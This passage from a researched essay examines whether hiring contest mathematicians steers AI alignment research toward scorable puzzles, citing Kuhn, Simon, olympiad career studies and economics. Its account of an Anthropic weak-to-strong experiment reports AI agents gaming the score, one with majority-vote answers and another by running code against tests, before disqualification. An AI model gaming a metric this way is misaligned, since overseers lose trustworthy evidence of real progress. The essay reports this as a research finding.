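# How selecting puzzle-solvers shapes which alignment problems get worked on

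## The question and the ways selection could shape research

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act on the intentions and values of the people they serve, including systems that become more capable than the people overseeing them. Organisations in the field have often looked for recruits who excel at problems with known answers. Some have tried to recruit medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly world mathematics contest for school students, and others set applicants timed coding tests. Puzzle-solver selection means choosing people by their performance on problems that somebody has already stated exactly and knows how to mark.

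Selecting puzzle-solvers may affect which questions researchers and organisations choose to work on. People who have spent years on contest problems might steer alignment toward questions they can state exactly and score, and neglect those that nobody has yet clearly defined. They might also make no difference. Funders, employers and conference reviewers could be pushing the field toward scorable questions regardless of who works in it, or those questions could be the right ones to work on.

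### A task with a score and a problem without one

A problem is well-posed when its statement is exact enough that people agree on what would count as a solution. Weak-to-strong supervision, in the form that the AI company Anthropic gave it in 2026, is about as well-posed as alignment gets. A small, weak AI model supplies the labels from which a more capable model learns, and some of the labels are wrong. The weak model stands in for humans, the strong one for a future AI that they can't fully follow. The task is to find a training method that gets more out of the strong model than its teacher knows. The score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

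$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model, weak labels} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong model, true labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

Each term is a model's performance on the same held-out test. A PGR of 0 means that the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means that it did as well as it would have with correct labels. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel for five days at a cost of about $18,000, reached 0.97. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the same experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues call a task like this, where the score settles which result is better, "outcome-gradable", and add that most alignment research is not.

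An ill-defined problem is one where part of the work is deciding what the question is and what would answer it. For example, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists finding a formal definition of honesty as an open problem. The institute studies debate, a training scheme in which AI systems argue under rules meant to make honest, accurate answers the winning strategy. The scheme currently targets correctness, which differs from honesty because an honest speaker can be mistaken. But there is no known answer against which to check a proposed definition of honesty. Researchers may disagree about whether a model lies if it has no settled belief on the matter, or if it picks out true statements that mislead. They will then prove different theorems, with no score to show whose definition is right. Yet UK AISI chose honesty partly because it is "relatively easy to be precise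 about" compared with other aspects of alignment.

Both conceptual and empirical research include well-posed problems and problems that are not yet well-posed. Conceptual research clarifies what a problem is by argument, definition or theory, while empirical research tests claims by experiments on AI models. Agent foundations, the search for mathematical definitions of agency, goals and reasoning as a basis for alignment, is conceptual, but once researchers have fixed a definition, proving things about it is as well-posed as an olympiad problem. In interpretability, an empirical field that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network, researchers still have to decide what counts as an explanation. Empirical researchers often avoid this kind of difficulty by using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets them compare systems or methods without first agreeing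 on what the concept means.

### What makes a problem a puzzle

The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn gave the classic account of puzzles in 1962, in chapter IV of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. He argued that in ordinary periods scientists work within a paradigm, a body of accepted achievements and methods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn*, a paradigm's functions are to supply puzzles and the tools for solving them. A puzzle is a problem that can test a person's skill, and Kuhn sets two conditions for a problem to count as one.

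A puzzle, in Kuhn's sense, needs an assured solution. Kuhn imagined a jigsaw whose pieces come at random from two different boxes. Very likely nobody can solve it, so we learn nothing about people from their failure to solve it. A puzzle also needs rules about what counts as a solution and the steps allowed to reach it. A child can scatter jigsaw pieces on a table and make a picture, possibly a better one than the picture on the box, without having solved the jigsaw.

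Anthropic found that it needed rules in its own experiment. On the mathematics problems, one AI agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and had the strong model always choose it, without the teacher's help. On the coding problems, where the strong model was supposed to judge whether a program was correct, an agent ran the program against some tests instead. Anthropic disqualified both because their high scores had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher.

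Kuhn deliberately left importance out of his requirements for a puzzle. The really pressing problems, such as a cure for cancer or a lasting peace, are "often not puzzles at all", mostly because they may have no solution. A scientific community mainly admits problems that its paradigm lets it assume are solvable. It rejects others as metaphysical, as belonging to another discipline, or as too problematic to be worth the time, so it can lose touch with socially important questions that its concepts can't express. Kuhn found this acceptable because such questions can be a distraction, and normal science moves fast because researchers stick to problems where failure would be their own fault. One of the chapter's examples supports persisting with existing laws. Eighteenth-century scientists kept failing to derive the moon's motion from Newton's laws, and some wanted to alter the law of gravitation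 at small distances. The law was left unchanged, and in 1750 one scientist got the derivation to work.

Alignment has no paradigm of that strength. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that researchers hold rival ideals of alignment and need to understand what they disagree about before anyone can measure it. So researchers can't assume that the field's central problems have solutions, and it matters a great deal whether they can turn those problems into puzzles without replacing them with different problems.

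Two papers from 1973 suggest opposite answers. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Herbert Simon (1973) listed six marks of a well-structured problem, beginning with a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. Designing an original house fails nearly all of them. The architect has no such test, can't list all the possible materials in advance (Simon's examples include ice and camel hides) and can't fully predict the building from the plans. Frank Lloyd Wright designed roofs that leaked for this last reason. But Simon denied any real boundary between the two kinds of problem. Even proving a theorem becomes ill structured once the solver may use an idea from outside the original statement. Problems start out ill structured, and people give them structure when preparing them for a solver. Much of the effort goes into that preparation.

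Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, drew a sharp division between kinds of problems that Simon placed on a continuum. They wrote that science deals with "tame" problems, while social policy deals with "wicked" ones, which nobody can definitively describe, in societies that don't agree on what the public good is. If honesty in an AI is like Simon's house, formalising it takes skill but is ordinary work. If it is more like equity in social policy, any formal version will impose an answer to a question that people still dispute. Simon's view looks right for many technical pieces of alignment, but much less convincing for questions about whose values a system should serve.

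### Four routes from hiring to the agenda

Selecting puzzle-solvers could change which alignment problems get worked on by affecting who applies, who passes the screening, what the recruits choose to work on, and how leaders recast problems to attract such people.

An organisation that advertises for contest winners changes its pool of applicants before it reads any applications. A philosopher or a historian of technology who sees the advertisement may conclude that the job isn't meant for them and not apply. The organisation has no record of people who never applied, so this effect could be large and still be very hard to study.

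The effect of the screen is easier to put in numbers. Here is an invented example. A pool of 1,000 applicants varies in two skills, solving puzzles and formulating problems, each with a bell-curve distribution. The two skills correlate at 0.3, a modest positive link. The organisation hires the top tenth on puzzle skill alone. The cut then falls 1.28 standard deviations above the pool's average (the standard deviation being the usual unit of spread), and the average recruit stands well above the cut:

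$$E[\text{puzzle} \mid \text{hired}] = \frac{\varphi(1.28)}{0.10} \approx 1.75, \qquad E[\text{formulation} \mid \text{hired}] = 0.3 \times 1.75 \approx 0.53$$

where φ is the height of the bell curve at the cut. The average recruit beats about 96 per cent of the pool at puzzles and about 70 per cent at formulating problems. The screen has therefore raised formulation skill. It has raised it by only three tenths as much as hiring directly on formulation would have done, since that would have given recruits an average of 1.75 on formulation. Put in heads, about 22 of the 100 recruits are among the pool's 100 best formulators, where a lottery would have caught 10. The other 78 of those best formulators go home.

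Hiring on the sum of the two skills would do far better, with recruits averaging about 1.41 on each. But that requires measuring formulation, which is harder than scoring a puzzle because a research proposal has no answer key. If interviewers' ratings of formulation correlate with the real skill at less than 0.3, the puzzle test is a better way to find good formulators than the ratings are.

Studying existing staff would not settle how closely the skills are correlated, because a correlation weakens when it is measured only among people already selected, an effect statisticians call range restriction. Among the 100 recruits, who are all good at puzzles, the correlation falls from 0.3 to about 0.13. The 0.3 is a made-up figure, and the conclusion depends on it. If the correlation were 0.8, the worry about the screen would mostly go away. Simon's later *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987)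 lists formulating significant problems as one of many tasks scientists set themselves, alongside finding laws in data and designing experiments. This is a reason to expect separate skills, but it doesn't show how separate they are.

The example so far covers only what recruits can do, and a test of ability won't reveal what they want to do. If we also assume in this invented example that puzzle skill correlates at 0.5 with a liking for problems that have checkable answers, the recruits average 0.88 standard deviations above the pool in that liking. The same hundred people are then better than the pool at formulating problems, but they also have a stronger preference for problems that are already formulated. If they choose their own projects, the agenda may drift toward puzzles even though the organisation has gained formulation skill. A manager could prevent this by assigning the projects.

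Kuhn's account complicates this, because in it the taste for puzzles comes partly from the work itself. People enter science for many reasons, such as wanting to be useful or to explore new territory. Once they are working on a normal research problem, their motivation is the conviction that enough skill will solve it, and Kuhn wrote of the fascination this holds for "the proper sort of addict". If the work creates the taste, recruits chosen on other grounds would acquire it too, and changing the selection criteria would make little difference.

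Research taste, the skill of judging which problems and approaches are worth pursuing before the results are in, differs from both ability and preference. Wen and colleagues doubt that it matters much where a score exists, since many varied attempts may find the good ideas anyway. Many attempts can substitute for taste in work on PGR because a computer can grade them all, but not in defining honesty, where someone has to judge each one.

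The remaining route, recasting, can take effect before anyone is hired. UK AISI's alignment team plans to turn proposals for aligning AI into sketches of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, and to identify the gaps. It expects to state many of the gaps as well-defined subproblems in existing fields such as theoretical computer science, then find and fund experts in those fields who don't yet work on alignment. The institute's grant programme takes a similar approach. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* explains that the agenda is organised as questions for particular disciplines because the institute wants "the best and the brightest across many fields" for the programme.

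Attracting recruits isn't the only motive for recasting problems this way. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* cites entropy, the concept that made information theory tractable, as a reason to hope that formalising other intuitive concepts will make intractable security problems approachable. Someone who wasn't hiring could want the same thing. The motive is even less clear in an older case. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to thinkers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about superintelligent AI as a threat to human existence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then turned their concerns into five technical problems, including reward hacking (an AI gaming its own measure of success) and scalable oversight (supervising an AI on work too hard or too plentiful for people to check directly). This was recasting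 on a large scale, but the history gives no evidence that anyone did it to attract a certain kind of recruit.

### Other causes of the same pattern

A funder who has to justify grants every year may favour projects with results to show, whoever carries them out. Not every funder does this. In *AI alignment topics*, an undated note on what some alignment funding was for, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expected the money to go to topics outside the usual paradigms of machine learning or to researchers with unusual backgrounds.

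Companies have reasons unrelated to hiring for working on puzzle-like problems. Several AI developers have published safety policies that require stronger safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold, so they need tests that detect when this happens. A better concept of honesty doesn't meet that need. Companies may also choose puzzles to suit AI agents rather than human researchers. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision for its experiment with AI agents because the task has a single objective measure, which makes it suitable for automation, and hiring policy played no part in that choice.

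Publication norms in machine learning also favour experiments and numbers. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a conceptual paper, answers the objection that it offers no citation analysis, interviews or surveys. It argues that one has to know what the disagreements are before choosing a method to measure them. A paper that reported a benchmark score would hardly need to justify its lack of conceptual analysis. UK AISI adds a cause that doesn't require bad incentives. Which research is most useful depends on what everyone else is doing, and this is hard to see, so researchers fall back on problems that are theoretically appealing or empirically tractable.

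Tractable work may also simply be the best work to do. Well-posed problems let strangers check one another's results and work in parallel, and UK AISI thinks the problems already stated could occupy ten times as many alignment theorists. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when a task is hard to supervise, such as judging whether an AI system is safe overall, the results will contain systematic errors that nobody detects, whether humans or AI agents do the work. That is a good reason to prefer checkable problems where there is a choice, but it doesn't show that solving them adds up to the overall judgement, which somebody will still have to make. Critics of the field go further and allege a streetlight effect, in which researchers search where it is easy to look rather than where the answer is likely to be. Even Wen and colleagues, who strongly favour scored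 tasks, accept that working on well-specified problems takes time away from the vaguer and riskier bets "that most need human judgment". They propose handing the well-specified problems to machines.

### What would tell the explanations apart

Counting the olympiad medallists at an institute can't show whether they shaped its agenda. An institute could be full of medallists proving theorems because the medallists steered it toward theorems, or because the founders chose theorems first and then hired people who could prove them. Dates help distinguish the two cases. If the agenda was already exact and mathematical before the recruiting began, selection can at most have kept it that way.

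The best evidence would come from changes that affect one cause at a time. If an organisation changes its entry test but not its funding or publishing habits, any later shift in the problems it works on suggests that the test mattered. If a grant comes with new conditions and the same staff change direction, the funder caused the shift. Applicants who just passed a test and those who just failed it are nearly alike in skill, so a difference in what they work on years later would reflect the opportunities that passing gave them more than their talents. To isolate preference, one could compare the problems chosen by colleagues with the same employer and the same freedom, some hired through contests and some not. If company interests matter, companies and non-profit groups with similar staff should work on different problems. If publication norms matter, the work a researcher sends to conferences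 should differ from what the same researcher posts informally. Evidence of recasting would be an earlier, vaguer version of the problem, together with a leader's own statement of why its form changed.

The claim that tractable work is best concerns results rather than people, so it needs a different kind of test. If the claim holds, solving the puzzle version of a problem should help with the original. Anthropic has begun to test this. The agents' best method, developed on chat data, scored a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline for coding. Their second-best method worked on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. When the team tried one of the leading methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with the company's production training system, the gain was half a point, which Wen and colleagues considered within the noise. They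 suspect their set-up was responsible, since they tried only one idea and one simple way of reading the model's preferences. They also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them.

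## Olympiad talent in mathematics

Contest and research mathematics share a subject, and both leave public records, so researchers have been able to check in unusual detail what contest success predicts. Each country may send up to six school students to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The contest lasts two days, with three problems and four and a half hours each day. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42, and slightly fewer than half of the contestants win a medal.

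### What a score predicts

*Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed all 4,710 people whose last IMO fell between 1981 and 2000. Because the sample was drawn from contestants rather than famous mathematicians, it includes people who never did any research. The study counted each person's mathematical papers and citations up to 2015. About 22 per cent of the contestants had earned a doctorate in mathematics, 1 per cent had spoken at the International Congress of Mathematicians, which is an honour, and 0.2 per cent had won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in the subject.

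To measure the link with contest scores, they fitted an equation for each outcome:

$$Y_i = \beta \cdot \text{score}_i + \text{year}_i + \text{country}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here Y is one person's outcome, β is the change in that outcome associated with one more point, and the year and country terms account for differences between contests and between national teams. Each additional point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of a doctorate, 2.6 per cent more papers and 4.3 per cent more citations. The standard deviation of scores was 11 points, or about a problem and a half. A contestant who scored 11 points more than another would therefore be 11 percentage points more likely to earn a doctorate, and would have about a third more papers and 60 per cent more citations. Points on the hard problems predicted these outcomes more strongly than points on the easy ones.

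High scorers publish more papers partly because they are more likely to become mathematicians. But *Talent matters* (Agarwal and Gaulé, 2018), an earlier draft of the same work, found that among those who became mathematicians, higher scorers were also more productive. These effects are large for such a select group, where range restriction should weaken the link between scores and productivity.

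International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gold medallists with a mathematics doctorate were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with doctorates from ten leading departments. But that ratio rests on about ten Fields medallists, and the prize has an age limit of 40, which may favour people who succeed early. A later study, *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024), avoided both problems by counting everyone who won any of 126 scientific prizes between 2010 and 2023. One in 56 IMO gold medallists had won such a prize, compared with one in 862 undergraduate alumni of Caltech, the most successful of the ten universities in the comparison.

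The same study covered the olympiads in physics, chemistry, informatics and biology, and the pattern doesn't hold across them. Chemistry contestants had won one prize and biology contestants none. Leaving science doesn't explain the chemistry result, since 66 per cent of the top chemistry scorers of 2000 took a doctorate, against 65 per cent in mathematics. Agarwal and colleagues doubt that the difference arises because research in other sciences depends more on equipment and luck, since IMO contestants also won 11 prizes outside mathematics. Mathematics contests may draw on a larger pool, or their problems may capture a more general ability, but nobody yet knows the reason. An employer in a field without its own olympiad therefore can't tell from these results whether contest scores would predict as much there as in mathematics or as little as in biology.

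Contestants from low-income countries were also about 15 percentage points less likely to take a mathematics doctorate than contestants with the same score from high-income countries, where 26 per cent took one. They produced about 29 per cent fewer papers and received about 43 per cent fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaule give these shortfalls as 34 and 56 per cent, but those figures are differences in logarithms. They couldn't identify the cause. Poorer countries have weaker universities, and their graduates may need better-paid work sooner. Contestants with the same score may also have had different motives, since some may have entered to get into a university rather than out of interest in mathematics.

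*Career paths of the International Mathematics Olympiad (IMO) medalists* (Yuret, 2024) partly conflicts with the 2018 draft. Yuret traced 2,785 medallists from 1986 to 2005 and found that the income of their home country made no difference to how often they became academic mathematicians, though medallists from richer countries performed better once they were academics. The later years in Yuret's sample may explain some of the conflict, because the 2018 draft found that the gap shrank over time, except among the highest scorers.

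Winning a medal could itself help a contestant's later career. Agarwal and Gaulé compared contestants who had just reached a medal threshold with those who had just missed it, and found no effect of the medal on later achievement. The prestige of a medal is therefore unlikely to explain the link between Olympiad scores and later research. Training might still explain it, since contestants on both sides of the threshold had trained for years. The comparison also excludes people who never competed, and Agarwal and Gaulé accept that some people excel at research without scoring well on such tests or enjoying them.

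### Problem solvers and theory builders

Predicting how much research people will publish doesn't reveal which problems they will choose, because a paper that settles an old conjecture counts the same as one that introduces a new concept. Agarwal and Gaule didn't examine what their contestants worked on, although the doctoral database they used lists dissertation topics. No study seems to have tracked which branches of mathematics medallists chose.

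The closest evidence is about occupations, and it is limited. Among the 2,272 medallists whose jobs Agarwal and Gaule looked up, each additional point scored was associated with an increase of 0.7 percentage points in the share working in academic mathematics and 0.2 percentage points in the share working in other academic subjects. But mathematics was also the more common career, at 26 per cent versus 11 per cent among medallists from high-income countries, so the two increases are fairly similar in proportion. Strong contestants also differ in what they want to study. *Career Paths of European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO) Medalists* matched EGMO medallists with boys who had competed at the IMO and found that the girls were less likely to choose mathematics at university.

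Mathematicians have described how they differ in choosing problems. In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, Gowers distinguishes problem solvers, who try to understand mathematics in order to solve problems, from theory builders, who solve problems in order to understand mathematics. Most mathematicians see truth in both views, so he is describing priorities rather than exclusive types. His example of a theory builder is Michael Atiyah, who told an interviewer that he practically never started with a goal except understanding; he moved around, talked to people, and questions emerged. His example of a problem solver is Paul Erdős, who left behind an enormous number of exact problems. Drossbucket's *two types of mathematician linkdump* (2017) lists similar divisions by Gian-Carlo Rota and Freeman Dyson.

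Contest mathematics resembles Erdős's work much more than Atiyah's. IMO problems come from geometry, number theory, algebra and combinatorics, and contestants have to solve them more or less from first principles. CMS Notes' *On Contests* notes that whole areas, including category theory, algebraic geometry and mathematical statistics, don't lend themselves to contest problems. Students who discover mathematics through contests will therefore meet some areas early and others late. Even mathbabe's critical post *math contests kind of suck* (2011) grants that contests show children kinds of mathematics their schools never teach.

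Gowers's main purpose was to defend problem solving against the charge that it produces isolated curiosities, and one of his examples bears directly on whether exact problems are shallow. Let R(k) be the smallest number of people at a party that guarantees either k mutual acquaintances or k mutual strangers. For k = 3 the answer is six. Erdős found a lower bound by tossing a coin for every pair of guests to decide whether they know each other. Among N guests, the expected number of groups of k who are all acquainted or all strangers is

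$$\binom{N}{k}\,2^{\,1-\binom{k}{2}}$$

If this is less than one, as it is when N is about $2^{k/2}$, some outcome of the coin tosses contains no such group, so R(k) must be larger than N. The proof takes a few lines. Mathematicians learned from it to choose things at random when they can't construct them, and then used this method on many other problems.

The known upper bound for the party problem was about $4^k$. Gowers spent many months trying to replace the 4 with something smaller, and nobody had managed it when he wrote. He was almost embarrassed to admit this, since many colleagues would call the question "more of a puzzle than a serious mathematical problem". He valued the question because the existing argument looks only at small neighbourhoods of a few points, while a better bound seemed to need an argument about the whole network, and no model for one existed. That difficulty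 kept recurring in the subject, and although nobody could state it exactly, the party problem was an exact question whose solution would almost certainly require overcoming it.

This is the best case for working on puzzles in a field whose real questions are vague, but it depends on picking the right puzzle. Gowers and others had tried and failed for a long time, so he could tell that a trick made for this one problem was unlikely to solve it. Contests give no practice in this kind of judgment, called research taste, because a committee chooses the problems.

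John D. Cook's *Problem solvers and theory builders* quotes a passage from the book *Mathematics without Apologies* that suggests the two cultures are closer than they seem. Alexander Grothendieck and Robert Langlands were among the most ambitious theory builders in mathematics, but according to the book, they meant everything they built for specific problems with ancient roots. If so, a contestant who loves definite questions might still end up building theories when a question is hard enough to require one.

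In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the geometer William Thurston objected to the picture of mathematics as proving stated propositions. He argued that it fails to explain where the questions come from, and that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand mathematics, however many theorems they prove. He also described how a field can drift toward formal work without any change in who joins it. Mathematicians in one group share ways of thinking that never get into their papers. Newcomers read the papers and take them literally, so the formal machinery, which is easier to write down, gradually crowds out these ways of thinking.

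There is little sign that contest winners have pulled mathematics toward puzzles. Geometry and topology dominate the Fields Medal, according to *The prestige and status of research fields within mathematics* (2020), and Gowers places geometry among the subjects where wide knowledge of existing theory counts for most. Former IMO medallists nevertheless won 12 of the 22 Fields Medals awarded between 1994 and 2014. In 2026 two of the four winners, Yu Deng and Jacob Tsimerman, were former IMO medallists (IMO, 2026). Contest success evidently doesn't keep people out of theoretical subjects, but someone who works in one can still be a problem solver. Grigori Perelman, an IMO gold medallist, is famous for proving a conjecture in topology that Henri Poincaré had posed about a century earlier. In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, Corfield (2007) found that the blog of Terence Tao, another gold medallist,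 showed a different aesthetic from the one his own theory-minded circle admired. Corfield knew of no better description of the difference than Gowers's distinction, though he warned readers to be careful with the labels.

Mathematics also had strong pressures away from problem-solving. Gowers reported that theory-building subjects were much more fashionable, and that students suited to one culture could find themselves under pressure to work in the other. Agarwal and Gaule counted 665 IMO medallists with mathematics doctorates, against about 89,000 mathematics doctorates awarded between 1990 and 2010. At less than 1% of the total, medallists could hardly redirect a discipline with settled tastes. A young institute that recruits through olympiads could easily have a much larger share of them and fewer settled tastes.

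### Whether contests teach the wrong habits

Thurston (1990), in *Mathematical Education*, complained that contests favour quickness over depth, and puzzles with a hidden trick over realistic problems that need a systematic and persistent approach. He compared them to spelling bees. Spelling has some connection with good writing, but many good writers spell badly and would be discouraged from writing if people confused the two skills. He knew many top mathematicians who had not been good at contests. He also worried that slower students may conclude they lack the gift and give up. Studies that begin with IMO contestants can't measure how many students are lost this way.

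A more specific complaint is that contest problems always have solutions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) contrasts this, and the large archive of past problems that students can train on, with research, where a statement may be false, beyond existing methods or even undecidable. In research it is also hard to tell whether a partial result means anything. A contestant who has made no progress after an hour knows that they have missed something and should keep looking, while a researcher has to consider whether the question is wrong. Someone who spent their teens on contests has thousands of hours of practice at the first situation and perhaps none at the second, and may come to prefer questions that seem to have answers.

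Contests arguably teach persistence. An IMO contestant has an average of 90 minutes per problem, while an ordinary school exercise takes a few minutes, so contests may be the first place where a gifted student has to keep working after getting stuck. Believing that a solution exists can also help in research, as it did for the astronomers in Kuhn's example of the moon's motion. Thurston would have answered that 90 minutes is still a sprint. Liu says a person spends months or years exploring a research problem.

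Neither side has much data. The greater predictive power of the hard problems could reflect persistence, but it could equally reflect raw ability. Agarwal and colleagues note that there is even less evidence on the value of training for the IMO than on the value of winning. The complaint about guaranteed answers is plausible for people who go straight from contests to choosing their own research questions. It is weaker for those who have done a doctorate in between, because spending several years on a problem that may not work out teaches them not to expect a solution.

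### When machines get full marks

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their AI systems had scored 100 per cent on that year's IMO. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that seven of the 666 human contestants did the same. The companies received the problems after the students had sat the exam and had to submit answers within a time limit. In 2024, Google's systems had reached silver-medal level but took two to three days on problems that students get nine hours to solve. In 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold.

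AI achieved full marks at the IMO after it had done harder mathematics. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model had already disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points in the plane can be exactly the same distance apart. According to Liu, many mathematicians thought the result worthy of a top journal. It is understandable that the perfect score came later, because it allows no slips on six problems chosen by somebody else, whereas a laboratory working on open problems can try many and publish what works. OpenAI's October 2026 release contained 372 families of results from about 4,000 attempted problems. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Lean is a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

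A supervised exam still measures how good a person is at contest problems, and AI doesn't change the careers of people who competed in 1990. What a medal tells an employer depends on why they wanted medallists. If they wanted people to solve exactly stated problems, a medal matters less now because that skill, like fast mental arithmetic, is no longer scarce. If they wanted people who would go on to do original research, a medal may still be informative. But the evidence for that comes from mathematicians who had to do most of the proving themselves, and nobody can yet know whether the same teenagers will stand out when machines do much of it. Take-home tests are less reliable than the IMO because an employer can't tell whose work they are marking.

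Liu expects most mathematicians to agree that work machines can easily do will eventually lose its value, at least in hiring decisions. Liu divides research into six stages: discovering phenomena and proposing conjectures, solving problems, checking solutions, understanding why a proof works, communicating it, and applying it. The AI agents Liu helps to build are meant for solving and checking. That leaves people to find the questions and understand the answers, the work that concerned Thurston and that IMO scores have never measured directly. Mathematicians disagree about how long this will remain human work. Liu describes one camp that considers AI still weak at exposition, theory-building and real innovation, and plans to keep finding whatever it does badly, and another that believes AI has already superseded human mathematics entirely.

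## Mathematical skill and neglected questions in economics

Leading economics departments screen most of their future researchers for mathematical skill. Williams College's *Thinking Ahead to PhD programs in Economics* tells undergraduates that good mathematics grades will improve their chances of getting into a top doctoral programme. In a 2006 blog post, *Why Aspiring Economists Need Math*, the Harvard economist Gregory Mankiw urged students to take mathematics "until it hurts", though he allowed that admissions committees might be too fond of it. One of his reasons was that mathematics courses are "one long IQ test" that shows departments who is really smart. Economists have argued for decades about whether this emphasis on mathematics has narrowed the questions they ask.

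### Hard and soft research

*Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics* (Akerlof, 2020) argues that economics rewards "hard" (exact) research over "soft" research, so economists neglect important topics that are difficult to study exactly. *The Short-Termism of 'Hard' Economics* (Noy and Noy, 2022) describes this as a preference for mathematics over verbal argument, numbers over interviews, and evidence about causes over description. For example, a mathematical model of how buyers react when they can't judge a used car is hard, while a year spent listening to car dealers is soft, even if it takes more skill.

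Economists like to place their subject near physics and far from sociology, so soft work seems to lower its standing. Hardness is also easier to judge than importance. Two referees can agree that a proof is correct but never agree on whether the theorem was worth proving, so an editor who wants a defensible decision will rely on the proof. These decisions influence appointments, because publishing in one of five leading journals does more for an economist's chances of tenure than any other achievement. Editors from a handful of American departments control most of those journals.

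In an earlier lecture, Akerlof (2017), in *Sins of Omission*, described this as a multi-tasking problem. When an employer rewards only some of a worker's tasks, the worker neglects the others. An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose journals give each paper marks out of ten for importance and for hardness, and put a weight w on hardness:

$$\text{reward} = (1-w)\times\text{importance} + w\times\text{hardness}$$

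A hypothetical study of how banks hide their risks, based on interviews and court records, scores 9 for importance and 2 for hardness. A study of bank fees with excellent data scores 4 and 8. If w, the weight on hardness, is 0.4, the study of hidden risks scores 6.2 overall and the study of fees scores 5.6. If w rises to 0.5, they score 5.5 and 6.0, and all researchers who want to advance their careers switch to fees. Real researchers differ in their skills and interests, so some would stay with hidden risks, but a small change in the weight could still leave an important topic with almost no researchers.

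The bias also reinforces itself. Economists who succeed under these rules go on to referee papers and sit on tenure committees, where they favour work like their own. Akerlof called the method a profession converges on in this way "Do-What-I-Do". The bias hurts new ideas most, because nobody has had time to make them exact. It also gives researchers a reason to stay in narrow specialties, where the tools already exist.

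### What economists left out

Akerlof's main example is the financial crisis of 2008. Standard macroeconomic models derived the economy's behaviour from simple assumptions about how households and firms make choices. Many economists studied departures from these assumptions, such as a bank's incentive to gamble when it is close to failure, but they usually changed one assumption at a time. The economist Ricardo Caballero explained that such papers surround a mechanism with "assumptions designed to kill unwanted effects that would pollute the message". This is a sensible way to understand one mechanism, but it could not reveal a crisis in which several mechanisms interacted.

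Statistics would not have helped much either, because only a few institutions were large enough for their failure to set off a crash, and their managers had reasons to hide their risks. Akerlof thought the problem needed something closer to a forensic investigation, and economists had little incentive to carry one out. The approved methods were badly suited to the question, but softer ones might not have predicted the crisis, since an investigator would still have had to find out what the managers were hiding.

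His other example is the stories people tell themselves when they make decisions. Sociologists and anthropologists learn about these stories by spending long periods among the people they study. Economists more often assume that people maximise profit or their own satisfaction, which is easier to put in an equation.

Noy and Noy find the same kind of neglect in ordinary published work. For almost any outcome, such as income or school results, economists have written hundreds of papers on whether one particular factor affects it, but very few on which factors explain most of the differences. The narrow question suits a journal article with a clean statistical design, while the broad one may need a book, and economists get little credit for books.

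Climate change shows how this can happen inside a topic that economists do study. William Nordhaus's influential model of the climate and the economy links warming to economic damage with a single equation:

$$D = 0.00236 \times (\Delta T)^2$$

Here D is the share of world output lost and ΔT is the rise in temperature since preindustrial times, in degrees Celsius. Three degrees of warming reduces output by about 2 per cent, and six degrees reduces it by about 8.5 per cent. Economists did study climate change, but their equation treats 0.00236 as certain and omits the small chance of catastrophe, which worried many people most. Noy and Noy blame the demand for models that are simple enough to solve and economists' reluctance to use expert forecasts of events that have never happened.

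### What graduate students thought it took to succeed

In *The Making of an Economist*, Colander and Klamer (1987) asked just over 200 doctoral students at six leading American departments (Chicago, Columbia, Harvard, MIT, Stanford and Yale) how important various qualities were for getting ahead. Colander (2005) repeated the survey in *The Making of an Economist Redux*, adding Princeton and using a sample of similar size. The table gives the percentage of students who called each quality "very important".

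| Quality | 1987 | 2005 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Being good at problem-solving | 65 | 51 |
| Excellence in mathematics | 57 | 30 |
| Being interested in, and good at, empirical research | 16 | 30 |
| Thorough knowledge of the economy | 3 | 9 |

In the earlier survey, 68 per cent called a thorough knowledge of the economy unimportant. In the later one, 51 per cent still did.

These are students' beliefs about what leads to success. Even if the students misjudged the job market, their beliefs could affect the direction of research, because they were deciding what to learn and what to write about. The answers don't show that the students found the economy dull, since someone who came to graduate school to understand unemployment could have given the same answers.

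The fall in the figure for mathematics is also hard to interpret. Departments may have come to value mathematics less. But a higher admission standard could have produced the same fall through range restriction, since nearly every student would have been good at mathematics. The rise in the figure for empirical research makes a real change in values more likely.

Colander himself thought economics had changed. In an article on his later book, Times Higher Education describes the shift as modest but definite, after "a long detour into mathematical reductionism". His remaining complaint was about teaching. In *Creating the Right Blend of Economists* (2011), Colander observed that most students would never use many of the general techniques from their compulsory courses, in research or in a job, and that the courses had become mainly a hurdle. If so, departments were still using mathematics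 to sort students after the profession had begun to want other things from them.

### The defence of hard methods

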